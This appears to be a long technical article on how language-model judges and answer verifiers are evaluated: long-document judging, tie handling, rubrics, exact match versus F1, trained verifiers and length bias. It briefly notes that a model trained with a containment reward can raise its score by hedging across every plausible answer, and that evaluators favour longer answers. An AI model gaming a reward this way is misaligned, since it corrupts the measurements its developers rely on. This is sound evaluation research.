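Each answer appears to contain only one error, although the paper's description is ambiguous. It gives one insertion per 1,000 tokens, which could also mean that the longest answers have eight errors each. But if an answer of 1,000 tokens has one possible position for an error, an answer of 2,000 tokens has two, and so on up to eight, there are 36 combinations of length and position. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200 pairs, which is exactly the paper's total. Putting all the errors into the same answer would give only 1,600 pairs.

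GPT-4o found the errors fairly reliably in answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and less reliably in longer ones. It was better at finding errors near the beginning or end of an answer than in the middle. Researchers have found the same pattern when language models search long documents for a piece of information. The scalar model's accuracy fell much less as the answers grew longer, but it was more accurate when the error came near the end.

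A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's decline. Recognising the harmful phrases takes no special knowledge, and GPT-4o itself wrote the false statements. The kind of error also stayed the same at every length. If each pair did contain several errors, the decline would be more striking, because the longer answers would have given GPT-4o more chances to notice one.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model's training data is the cause. Both texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later, so the model may learn to concentrate on the later part. This would explain why it attends more to the answer than to the prompt, but not why it attends more to the end of an answer than to the beginning, because two answers usually differ from their first sentence onwards. Another possible reason is that a scalar model calculates its score from its internal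 state at the end of the text, which recent sentences may influence more strongly. The experiment does not test either explanation.

One of the two evaluators stayed about as accurate on longer answers, so accuracy does not have to fall sharply with length. But a test of only two evaluators cannot show that scalar models in general handle length better than generative judges, especially as these two also differ in size, developer and training, and GPT-4o came last of the 22 models on the main benchmark. They may also have processed different amounts of text at once. If GPT-4o was given both versions together, as in the main benchmark, it had to process up to 16,000 tokens for one verdict, while the scalar model scores each answer separately.

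The matched pairs also make the task easier for a scalar model than real comparisons are. The two versions are identical apart from one statement, so even a tiny penalty for the error puts them in the right order. Two reports by different authors differ in thousands of other ways, and each difference can move the score. Suppose that an error lowers the score by d, and that all the other differences add a random amount to the gap, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. The report without the error then wins with a probability of

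P = Φ(d / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the better report wins 84% of the time. With s = 2, it wins only 60% of the time, although the model penalises the error just as much. In the inserted-error test s is close to zero, so the scalar model's good results on long answers may not carry over to reports that were written independently.

If an evaluator is weak at certain positions, the effect depends on how often errors occur there in real answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put five related factual questions into one prompt and gave it to 16 language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered the first question correctly 51% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. Errors also came in runs. After three wrong answers in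 a row, the next was right 24% of the time. If larger models writing reports follow a similar pattern, an evaluator that detects errors best near the end would catch more of them than one that performs equally well throughout but is less accurate overall.

### What LongJudgeBench measures

LongJudgeBench is closer to real use than the inserted-error test because it uses complete documents and expert verdicts instead of artificial errors. However, it doesn't isolate length and position as the inserted-error test does, so several causes of failure can act at once. Chen and colleagues assembled its 1,944 test cases from six datasets, with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. They tested Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

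Each judge worked under up to four conditions: no extra material, a rubric, reference material, or both a rubric and reference material. The reference material was a correct answer, an expert-written report or relevant evidence, depending on the task. Creative writing has no suitable references, so judges evaluated it only with a rubric or with no extra material.

The main measure is accuracy. For checking final answers, it is the share of verdicts that match the experts' labels. For the other tasks, it is the share of document pairs that the judge and the experts rank the same way. If a judge scores reports one at a time, the researchers compare the scores to determine which report it prefers. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the eight judges.

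| Documents | What the experts judged | No extra material | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-chain analysis | whether the final answer is correct | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| DeepResearch Bench | coverage, insight, instruction-following, readability | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | logical structure, presentation, bias | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
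| Scientific surveys: structure | organisation and hierarchy | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| Scientific surveys: content | accuracy, coverage, depth | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| Creative writing | creativity, style, emotional effect | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Systematic reviews | analytical depth and key findings | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Qwen3-Max with a reference has the best overall score, at 67.4%. Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and condition exceed 60%, and the average is 56.4%. GPT-5.2 never exceeds 54% overall, and Qwen3-32B scores lower with its reasoning mode (52.5%) than without it (57.6%). Good general performance therefore does not guarantee good judging of long documents. Stronger models have appeared since the experiment, so the absolute scores may be out of date.

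Length alone does not explain the differences between datasets. The surveys are by far the longest documents, but when the judges were given no extra material, they did at least as well on the surveys as on the clinical reviews. Within DeepResearch Bench, all four judges in the length analysis did best on the second-shortest quarter of the reports and worse on the shortest and longest quarters.

### How ties and failed verdicts lower the scores

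Chen and colleagues compare the average of 56.4% with a guessing rate of 50%, and conclude that judges do only slightly better than chance. This comparison is too pessimistic for some of the datasets, because a judge's tie counts as wrong unless the experts tie the pair too, which lowers the score that guessing would achieve. Suppose that the judge ties a share t of the pairs, the experts tie a share q, the ties are unrelated, and the judge guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

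chance level = t × q + (1 − t)(1 − q) / 2

Without any ties, this is 50%. If the judge ties half of the pairs and the experts tie none, it falls to 25%.

Without extra material, GPT-4o-mini orders more pairs correctly than incorrectly on RealDeepResearch, as the rank correlation τ_b between its scores and those of the experts is 0.29. Its accuracy of only 35% looks much worse than guessing, but if the experts never tied and no verdict failed, the two figures would mean that it tied about half of the pairs and ordered roughly 70% of the others correctly. GPT-5.2 has nearly the same accuracy, at 36%, but its scores are less informative, with a correlation of only 0.14.

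Judges that rarely declare ties lose accuracy when the experts' labels include them. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of paragraph-length answers and allowed the experts to call a pair equal. GPT-4o recognised the most ties of the seven models compared on this point, but only 9.2% of them in English and 14.6% in Chinese. If a fifth of the labels are ties, a judge that always picks a winner cannot score above 80%, and would score 40% on average by guessing. A developer who needs to know when two reports are equally good should therefore measure accuracy on ties separately.

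Some verdicts in LongJudgeBench failed for practical reasons. A prompt can exceed the model's context window (the amount of text it accepts), especially when it combines a long document with a reference and a rubric. Some models also refused to assess certain reports in RealDeepResearch, mainly on questions about criminal law. Chen and colleagues count these cases as wrong, which is sensible for measuring whether a judge can do the job. But this mixes poor judgement with problems that a developer can often solve by choosing another model or shortening the prompt, so developers should report the two separately.

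### Missing knowledge and the effect of a reference

The strongest evidence that judges lack knowledge comes from the long-chain analyses, where the judge must decide whether the final answer is correct. Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode scores 49.7% on its own and 78.8% when given the correct answer. The analysis is the same length in both cases, so length cannot explain the difference.

Judges that do poorly without a reference gain the most from one. GPT-4o-mini rises from 40% to 80%, while GPT-5.2, the best judge without a reference, rises only from 71% to 82%. We would expect this if the reference mainly supplies knowledge that the stronger model already has. But the reference also simplifies the task, because the judge can compare the final answer with the correct one without following the reasoning.

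A reference report or survey gives an evaluator an example of a good document, but that isn't enough to determine whether another one is good. References raise evaluators' average accuracy on RealDeepResearch by only 0.3 percentage points and lower it slightly on systematic reviews. On the structure of scientific surveys, they raise Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 71% to 82% but lower GPT-5.2's from 41.9% to 30.9%.

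GPT-5.2 ordered 103 of the 246 pairs correctly without the reference and 76 with it. The exact size of this fall is uncertain because the pairs come from only 41 survey topics. Ties and failed verdicts cannot fully explain it, because the correlation τ_b with the experts' rankings also fell, from 0.09 to −0.24. The negative value means that GPT-5.2 put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one when it had the reference.

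When GPT-4o-mini judged survey content with a reference, its correlation with the experts was −0.51. This suggests a systematic mistake, because a judge that could not tell the surveys apart would have a correlation near zero. The judge may have favoured something that the experts disliked, or it may have confused the ends of the scale, since the experts gave the best survey a 1 and the worst a 4. A developer who sees a strongly negative correlation should read some of the verdicts before concluding that the judge cannot assess long documents.

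Adding a rubric to the reference can worsen a judge's results. Qwen3-Max falls from 82% to 50% on survey structure when it gets both, although each improves its results when used alone. Chen and colleagues do not establish why. The judge has more text to process and two standards to reconcile, and either could be the cause. Developers therefore need to test a reference and a rubric together, even if each has proved useful separately.

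### When experts use different criteria

RealDeepResearch is the hardest dataset for the judges, but a lack of factual knowledge can explain only part of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues asked the experts to score logical structure, presentation and bias, and did not require them to check every fact. One of the four prompt styles used to generate the reports was meant to produce text that seems authoritative but has hidden flaws in its argument. To agree with the experts, a judge has to detect these flaws and weigh them against the rest of the report. The experts also considered how well the text worked with tables and figures, which a judge cannot assess if it receives only the text.

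A rubric can specify which qualities the judge should consider. On DeepResearch Bench, all eight judges scored about 70% with a rubric, compared with 38% to 64% without one. The judges may have differed mostly in the criteria they applied to reports, and the rubric may have removed that difference.

The benefit looks smaller when measured by rank correlation. The average Spearman correlation between the judges and the experts rose from 0.37 to 0.49. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 69%, but its correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.41. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from fewer ties, since a weighted sum of several scores can take more values than a single overall mark. On RealDeepResearch, a rubric raised the average accuracy by six points but the average correlation only from 0.29 to 0.32.

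Rubrics can also help a model judge one quality of a document but make it worse at judging another. With a rubric, GPT-5.2 improved from 42% to 72% on the structure of scientific surveys but fell from 33% to 20% on their content. This may be because a survey's structure is visible in its headings and section order, while judging its content requires knowing the field well enough to notice what is wrong or missing. A list of criteria does not provide that knowledge. The experiment did not test this explanation.

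### Polish and coverage taken for substance

A long answer can look thorough without addressing the question. Chen and colleagues describe a report on how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst in Gaussian, a program for computational chemistry. The user did not know how the molecule was oriented, so the main difficulty was choosing the field's direction. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences dealt with this problem. Most of the rest covered the program's syntax and other general matters. Qwen3-Max scored the report 9.26 out of 10, while the experts gave it 5.87.

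In another case, the user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method for sending data. Most of the report's 14,000 tokens described a different streaming method. The judge, Qwen3-Max, treated the two methods as the same and gave the report 8.85, while the experts gave it 5.37. The judge seems to have lacked the knowledge to see that the impressive detail was about the wrong method. Both cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they do not show how often they happen.

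In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) compared a model judge with an official examining committee. The committee examines candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part of the exam, candidates receive the facts of a case and write a judgment. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, took the exam. The committee marked their judgments by its usual criteria. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, with the criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

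| | Points available | Committee: GPT-4.1 / Claude / Bielik | GPT-4o: GPT-4.1 / Claude / Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total for the exam | 100 | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models would have passed on GPT-4o's scores and failed on the committee's. GPT-4o also gave the judgments similar totals, at most five points apart, while the committee's differed by up to 29. The two sets of scores were closest on language, at least for GPT-4.1 and Claude, whose judgments the committee found well written. One examiner remarked of GPT-4.1's text that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". According to the committee, the judgments cited provisions that did not apply and in some cases did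 not exist.

Missing knowledge cannot fully explain why GPT-4o missed the errors, because it had the correct analysis and could have seen that the judgments departed from it. However, it might also have needed the text of the statute to recognise an invented article of law. The study is small, with three judgments and one judge model, which was already old when the study appeared. The committee also knew that AI models had written the texts, which may have made it stricter, but this could hardly explain the gap between 0 and 28 points on legal provisions.

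Judges make similar mistakes on much shorter answers. Fan and colleagues collected 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions from examinations and an online forum. The answers are one or a few paragraphs long, and the judges see a reference that experts have checked. GPT-5 agreed with the experts' labels on 62.5% of the pairs, compared with 79.9% for three additional human experts. On the Chinese part, GPT-4o scored 53.2%, while always picking the longer answer scored 52.6%.

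Fan and colleagues read the explanations of two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, to see where they went wrong. The judges most often failed to identify an answer's key points or to penalise irrelevant and incorrect statements. Less often, they contradicted themselves or returned verdicts in the wrong format. The researchers had chosen pairs of answers similar in quality, so judges would probably do better on more typical pairs. Still, the results show that a judge can miss the substance of an answer only a few hundred words long, and a longer answer gives it more opportunities to do so.

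### Splitting an answer into single claims

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by checking an answer piece by piece. They list its factual claims, check each one separately, and report the share that are correct. Each check covers only about a sentence, however long the answer is, so an error in the middle gets as much attention as one at the end.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work, although their method is simpler. They wrote 600 prompts, each combining five factual questions on one topic, and also asked the 3,000 questions separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged both kinds of answers. For a combined answer, it received the five questions with their reference answers, looked for the passage that addressed each question, and marked each one correct or incorrect.

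To check the judge, a person labelled 250 facts from separate answers and 250 from combined ones. The judge agreed with the human labels on 92.0% of the first group and 94.8% of the second (94% in the paper's appendix), so there is no sign that it did worse on the combined answers. The standard errors are about 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points if the facts are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

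This result is encouraging, but it shows only that a judge can reliably look up known facts in a short text. The combined answers were not long by the standards of LongJudgeBench, because the models had only five questions to answer and were told to be clear and concise. The judge was also told which five facts to look for, so it did not have to divide the text into claims, decide which of them mattered or find evidence for them. The experiment does not show how well a judge would check a report of 10,000 tokens.

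An evaluator that checks an answer only against a list of five required facts will miss errors in anything else the answer says. For example, one of the prompts asks five questions about the Punic Wars. An answer could get all five right, falsely add that Hannibal burned Rome to the ground, and still get full marks. To catch added errors as well as omissions, the evaluator also needs to extract the claims from the answer.

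Long reports also contain so many claims that a checker with a small error rate raises many false alarms. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, five of them false, and the checker is right 92% of the time on both true and false claims. On average, it will flag 4.6 of the false claims and 15.6 of the 195 true ones, so about three out of four flags will be mistaken. It will flag about 10% of the report's claims as false, when only 2.5% are. An accuracy of 92% may be good enough for a single short answer. To find the few errors in a long and mostly correct report, the checker has to be far more accurate on true claims, or a person has to review what it flags.

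Checking claims one at a time can miss some faults. The report on electric fields could consist almost entirely of true statements and still fail to answer the user's question. Two sections can give different figures for the same quantity, and a checker may accept each figure if its sources also disagree. In the Polish exam, some judgments cited real provisions that were irrelevant to the point at issue, so checking only whether the provisions existed would have missed the mistake. An evaluator has to read more of the text at once to find such faults, which brings back the difficulties with length that splitting was meant to avoid.

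Splitting an answer into claims also does not give the evaluator new information. If it cannot verify a claim on its own, it needs a source to check against, such as a reference, the documents that the answer cites or web search results. A developer can check individual claims for factual accuracy and use a separate rubric to judge coverage, relevance and structure, but both methods have to be tested on documents of the intended length.

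## Checking short factual answers that are worded differently from the reference

Short factual answers can be hard to check because a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference. The reference for a chemistry question may be "NaCl" while the answer is "sodium chloride". A number can appear as 1000, as 10³ or in words. The answer may stand alone, form part of a sentence, appear in a box after pages of working, or include a date the question didn't ask for. A person can usually see that these forms state the same fact, but a program that compares characters or words may treat them as different answers.

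### Exact match and word-overlap F1

*Exact match* scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Before comparing the two texts, programs usually lowercase them and remove punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so that "The Suez Canal." matches "Suez Canal".

*Word-overlap F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are also in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are also in the answer):

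F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is the film title "Dr. Socrates". A model answers "Dr. Socrates (1935)", which a reader would call correct. Exact match is 0 because of the added year. Two of the answer's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

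The table below adds invented answers to the same question. It also includes a third rule, *containment*, which accepts any answer that contains the whole reference as a phrase.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Contains the reference | A reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Socrates | 1 | 1.00 | yes | correct |
| Dr. Socrates (1935) | 0 | 0.80 | yes | correct |
| The film is Dr. Socrates, released in 1935. | 0 | 0.44 | yes | correct |
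| Socrates | 0 | 0.67 | no | incomplete |
| Dr. Strangelove | 0 | 0.50 | no | wrong |
| Dr. Socrates or Dr. Strangelove | 0 | 0.57 | yes | undecided |

F1 gives the wrong film a higher score than the correct sentence, so no pass mark could separate the right answers from the wrong ones here. F1 also doesn't measure whether the extra words are true, so "Dr. Socrates (1953)", which has the wrong year, would get 0.8 as well.

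If an answer contains all m words of the reference and k other words, its F1 is 2m / (2m + k). One extra word therefore lowers F1 to 0.67 when the reference has one word, but only to 0.95 when it has ten. F1 is most sensitive to wording when references are short, and short references are the most common in factual tests.

### When the scores fall but the answers are no worse

Gan and colleagues show how far these measures can differ from correctness. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using several short paragraphs of text. The reward came from SanSi, a small model that gives a probability to each of several candidate answers without seeing the reference. SanSi applies the same layers repeatedly, and the researchers used its probabilities after one, two, four or eight rounds.

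Claude Sonnet 5.5 then checked the trained model's answers to 3,000 test questions against the references. It was told to accept extra words if they only added detail. The results below are averages over three training runs for each reward.

| | Exact match | F1 | Graded correct | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 39.5 | 37.0% | 2.6 |
| Reward after one round | 9.6 | 29.1 | 37.5% | 5.5 |
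| Reward after eight rounds | 32.2 | 47.3 | 52.1% | 3.6 |

With the one-round reward, exact match fell by 23 points and F1 by 10, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 37%. Anyone who followed only exact match would have concluded that training had made the model much worse. With the eight-round reward, they would have missed a real improvement, because exact match did not change while the share of correct answers rose by 15 points.

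Exact match missed about one in eight correct answers before training with the one-round reward and about three in four afterwards, because the answers had become longer. It is therefore unreliable even for comparing a model with its own earlier version.

The total was stable, but scores on some question types changed. On questions labelled compositional in the dataset, the one-round reward raised the share of correct answers from 34.7% to 46.3%, while F1 fell slightly, from 30.7 to 28.6. On another type, the share of correct answers fell from 48.0% to 41.2%.

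The way the researchers calculated the reward partly explains the longer answers. They treated two answers as the same candidate if the F1 between them was at least 0.8. By the formula above, adding one word to an answer of two or more words always leaves the F1 between the two versions at 0.8 or higher. The reward therefore could not favour "Dr. Socrates" over "Dr. Socrates (1935)", so nothing pushed the model back towards the shorter form.

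These results depend on a model's grades. In checks by Gan and colleagues, the grader accepted all 9,144 exact matches and rejected all 499 answers that they had moved to a different question. When they reworded its instructions, it gave the same label to 97.4% of 500 answers. These checks cover the easy cases and the grader's consistency but include no human labels for answers with extra words, which are the difficult cases.

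The containment rule gives some independent support. With the one-round reward, the share of answers that contained the reference rose from 34.5% to about 38.5%, so the longer answers still contained the references. The experiment covers only one dataset and one small model, and the size of the effect will differ elsewhere.

### How a model-based verifier reaches a verdict

A model-based verifier has to find the final answer, compare it with the reference and return a verdict. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, describe the first two steps formally. If an answer r to a question q contains several candidates, the final answer is the candidate that best fits the question:

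final answer = the candidate a in r with the highest score S(a, q)

One example asks how many dogs are in a pool with two people if there are 24 legs in total. The reference answer is 5. A language model calculates that 24 legs make 12 people, subtracts the two people and concludes there are 10 dogs. This response contains several numbers, so the verifier has to identify 10 as the final answer, compare it with 5 and return "incorrect".

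Developers can make the first step easier by controlling what the verifier sees. They can extract the contents of the last box, or they can instruct the model to put its conclusion on the last line and give the verifier only that line. Both methods fail if the model doesn't follow the format. Developers can instead give the verifier the complete answer and let it find the conclusion.

The comparison depends on the kind of answer. For mathematics, the verifier should ignore small notation errors, simplify expressions and account for units. For symbols, it should treat "alpha" and "α" as the same, and for ordinary language it should compare meanings. A trained verifier such as xVerify reads the question, the answer and the reference and directly returns "correct" or "incorrect", without running a separate program for each kind of answer. This makes it flexible, but when it is wrong, the verdict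 does not show whether it picked the wrong candidate answer or compared the right one incorrectly.

### What xVerify learned from and how it did on new datasets

Chen, Yu and colleagues collected answers from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. The questions were multiple-choice, mathematical, short-answer or classification questions, in English, Chinese and a few other languages. The training set has 43,204 answers from 15 of the models. GPT-4o labelled each answer twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and any answers whose two labels differed.

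About 6,000 of the training answers are variants that the researchers made to teach the verifier different forms. They changed option letters to Roman numerals, wrote each mathematical reference in three to five equivalent ways, and rephrased the sentence that states the final answer. They then trained 14 verifiers, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The verifiers were tested on 6,468 answers, all labelled by people, to questions from seven datasets that were not in the training set. The table gives the accuracy of some of the verifiers and of other methods on two kinds of question.

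| Method | Short answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LM Eval Harness (general rules) | 45.1% | 18.5% |
| Math-Verify (rules for mathematics) | 52.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o with a judging prompt | 97.5% | 94.8% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 97.0% | 91.9% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 97.4% | 95.7% |

On short answers, even the smallest xVerify model is nearly as accurate as GPT-4o and far more accurate than the rule-based checks. Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict did not improve its overall accuracy on the new datasets, which was 96.2% without reasoning and 95.9% with it. On the other test set, which has 6,122 answers, reasoning first raised the cost from about $13 to $20.

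The figures for mathematics make the checkers look better than they are, because most of the answers they checked are wrong. The paper does not give the share of correct answers, but its accuracy and F1 figures imply that it is between 20% and 22%. This F1 uses the same formula as before, applied to verdicts instead of words. Rejecting every answer would therefore give an accuracy of about 79%, only about 9 points below Math-Verify's 87.7%. The smallest xVerify model accepts only about 75% to 80% of the correct mathematical answers.

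The new datasets are also more similar to the training data than "unseen" implies. One of them, MMLU-Redux, consists of corrected questions from MMLU, which is in the training set. Only 19% of the test answers come from the four language models whose answers were not used in training, and the paper does not report results for them separately. The overlap in questions matters because Singh and colleagues found that judges of mathematics are considerably more accurate on familiar questions.

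### Changing what a verifier sees and how much it can write

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, mostly from university courses and academic competitions. The language model QwQ-32B answered each question with its working and a boxed result. Its responses averaged 4,553 tokens. Experts judged about 45% of the answers correct. They marked an answer wrong if the boxed result was wrong, even when the working reached the right one.

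The researchers gave each verifier either the boxed result alone or the complete response, and limited the verifier's output to either 8 tokens or about 4,000.

The output limit mainly determines which models can be used as verifiers. Those that reason before their verdict, such as the Qwen3 models, returned nothing usable within 8 tokens. Those that answer immediately gain little from a longer limit. With complete responses, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify model had an accuracy of 90.0% under the short limit and 90.1% under the long one.

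Giving the verifier the complete response instead of only the boxed result has a less consistent effect. With the short output limit, the 9-billion-parameter xVerify model improved from 89.1% on boxed results to 91.0% on complete responses. But the small verifier R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 94.0% of the correct answers when given only the boxed result and 86.4% when given the complete response. The complete response can include a unit or definition missing from the boxed result, but it also contains intermediate results, which a small verifier may mistake for the final one.

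The next table covers complete responses and the long output limit. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 45% of the answers are correct.

| Verifier | Trained as a verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | yes | 90.1% | 85.5% | about 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 91.1% | 93.7% | about 11% |
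| Qwen3-32B | no | 84.7% | 90.3% | about 20% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | yes | 81.9% | 86.4% | about 22% |
| general-verify | yes | 79.0% | 93.0% | about 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are more accurate but reject too many correct answers, while general models accept too many wrong ones. The xVerify models fit this pattern, but two specialised verifiers in the table accept more wrong answers than the general model Qwen3-14B does. Qwen3-14B is also slightly more accurate than the best xVerify model in this setting (90.9%), even though every verifier used the prompt written for xVerify.

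The recall figures may be unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B has the same accuracy in physics under both output limits, but its published recall is 98% under one and 87% under the other. This difference is implausible because the model gives its verdict immediately under both limits, which suggests a mistake in the tables.

If the figures for xVerify are right, its main weakness is mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model accepts 96.5% of correct answers in chemistry but only 55.8% in mathematics, where Qwen3-14B accepts 80.1%.

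### Why some developers use graded scores

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for many subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They started with 638,000 college-level exam questions and removed the answer options, so a model has to write the answer itself. The reference answers average about four words, compared with fewer than two in common mathematics datasets. An answer of several words can usually be phrased in many ways, but exact match accepts only one.

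Researchers in one study considered rules too narrow for checking short factual answers, and their training results support this. When the training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the accuracy of a model rewarded by exact match fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with their trained verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

To train the verifier, Su and colleagues had a language model answer 40,000 of the questions four times each during its own training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each of the 160,000 answers with its reference and marked it 1 or 0. The verifier, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, then learned to reproduce these marks. Because the answering model was still improving, its answers varied in quality and included untidy formats, which may make the verifier more robust.

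The finished verifier reads the question, the reference and the last line of the answer. It can return a plain 1 or 0, or a graded score based on the probabilities that it gives to these two outputs:

score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the verifier gives a probability of 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", the score is 0.75. In six comparisons, models trained with graded scores were 1.5 to 5.3 points more accurate than those trained with plain verdicts. Su and colleagues argue that graded scores give the model more information when correctness is partial or ambiguous.

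However, the score measures the verifier's confidence that the answer is right, not the share of the answer that is right. The verifier was trained only on marks of 1 and 0, so nothing in its training makes 0.75 mean "three quarters correct". A score of 0.75 for "Socrates" could instead reflect uncertainty about whether the name without the title is enough.

Graded scores can also be useless if the verifier's probabilities are poor. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without special training as the verifier, the resulting model reached only 10.9% accuracy, compared with 31.2% when they used the trained verifier. They explain that small models may give low probabilities to correct answers even when their plain verdicts are right. Before using graded scores, a developer should therefore check both that the verdicts are accurate and that correct answers reliably get higher scores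 than wrong ones.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the final models on the exam questions, which weakens the evaluation. Any systematic mistake in its marks could have passed into the verifier and then raised the measured accuracy. The risk seems moderate, because its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a Cohen's kappa above 0.87 on these questions) and with human labels on 500 answers. But the researchers tested this agreement only on references about four words long, or 30 to 50 words in school mathematics.

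### Choosing between a rule and a verifier

A rule is enough if the developer controls the answer format and the reference has one natural form, such as an option letter or a whole number. It also takes little compute and is easy to inspect. For names, phrases and formulas, a rule can still make the first check. In the experiment by Gan and colleagues, the grader accepted every exact match, so a developer could have accepted those answers by rule and sent the grader only the rest. But exact matches made up only about half of the answers graded correct, so the grader would still have had to check the other half, as well as every answer it marked wrong.

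A trained verifier helps most when there are many answers to check and a large general model would be too slow or expensive. The results on VerifyBench suggest first comparing it with a general model of moderate size, because training a model as a verifier does not guarantee better verdicts. The choice also depends on whether rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones would do more harm.

Li and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of verifier, with a general model as a first filter and a specialised one to check the answers it accepts. This reduces the number of wrong answers accepted, but a correct answer is still rejected if either model rejects it. If Qwen3-14B and xVerify-8B-I both had to accept an answer, their combined recall would be between 79% and 85.5%, depending on how often they reject the same correct answers. A developer who is mainly worried about rejecting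 correct answers should instead send the rejected answers to a second verifier.

Graders need an explicit rule for answers that hedge between several candidates. For "Dr. Socrates or Dr. Strangelove", exact match gives no credit, F1 gives 0.57 and containment gives full credit. If containment is used as a training reward, a model can raise its score by listing every plausible name. Gan and colleagues had their grader label hedged answers separately when one of the candidates was right, and did not count them as correct. At most 0.7% of answers received this label under any reward, so the decision hardly affected their results.

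When a response replaced an earlier calculation with a new one, the people who labelled the data for Chen, Yu and colleagues used the final answer. They marked a long response as incorrect if it never settled on an answer.

References that list several answers cause another problem, because the list can mean either that any one answer is enough or that all are required. If a question asks for any film by a certain director, one title is enough, but if it asks for the names of someone's children, the answer has to include them all. The verifier cannot always distinguish the two cases, so the developer should state which applies in the prompt or with the reference.

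Verifiers can also disagree because their developers defined correctness differently. The labelling rules for xVerify require names, places and dates to match the reference strictly, whereas Gan and colleagues' grader accepts an added date. A verifier trained under the first rule might reject "Dr. Socrates (1935)" consistently with its labels. Developers can find such differences by writing several versions of the answer for each of a few dozen references: the bare fact, the fact with a true detail, the fact with a false detail, a full sentence, an incomplete name, a hedged answer and a similar but wrong answer. They then label each version by their own standard and compare the verifier's judgements with those labels.

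## How evaluators learn to prefer longer answers, and how training can correct it

Many evaluators have a *length preference*, a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. On tasks where good answers are usually long, this does little harm and can even raise accuracy, but it causes errors when the right answer is a date or a single sentence.

### A simple model of length preference

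Suppose that an evaluator's score depends only on an answer's quality and its length. The difference between the scores of two answers is then

score difference = a × quality difference + b × length difference

where a and b measure how strongly the score responds to quality and to length. Let a = 1 and b = 0.3, with length in hundreds of tokens, and let one answer be better by one point of quality. The sigmoid function of the Bradley-Terry model turns the score difference into the probability that the better answer wins.

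| The better answer is | Score difference | Probability that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens longer | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.83 |
| equally long | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 200 tokens shorter | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 400 tokens shorter | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0.45 |

The evaluator starts to prefer the worse answer once it is about 333 tokens longer than the better one. A correct one-line answer would win only 12% of the time against a flawed explanation 1,000 tokens longer.

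Average accuracy can hide this problem. If the two answers always differ by 200 tokens, an evaluator without a length preference is right 73% of the time. The evaluator in the table matches that average when the longer answer is better in 57% of the pairs, and exceeds it when that share is larger.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how much judges' accuracy can depend on the mix of answer pairs used to test them. It tested judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. The judges were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

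The paper also gives a simple measure of length preference:

length bias = accuracy when the chosen answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

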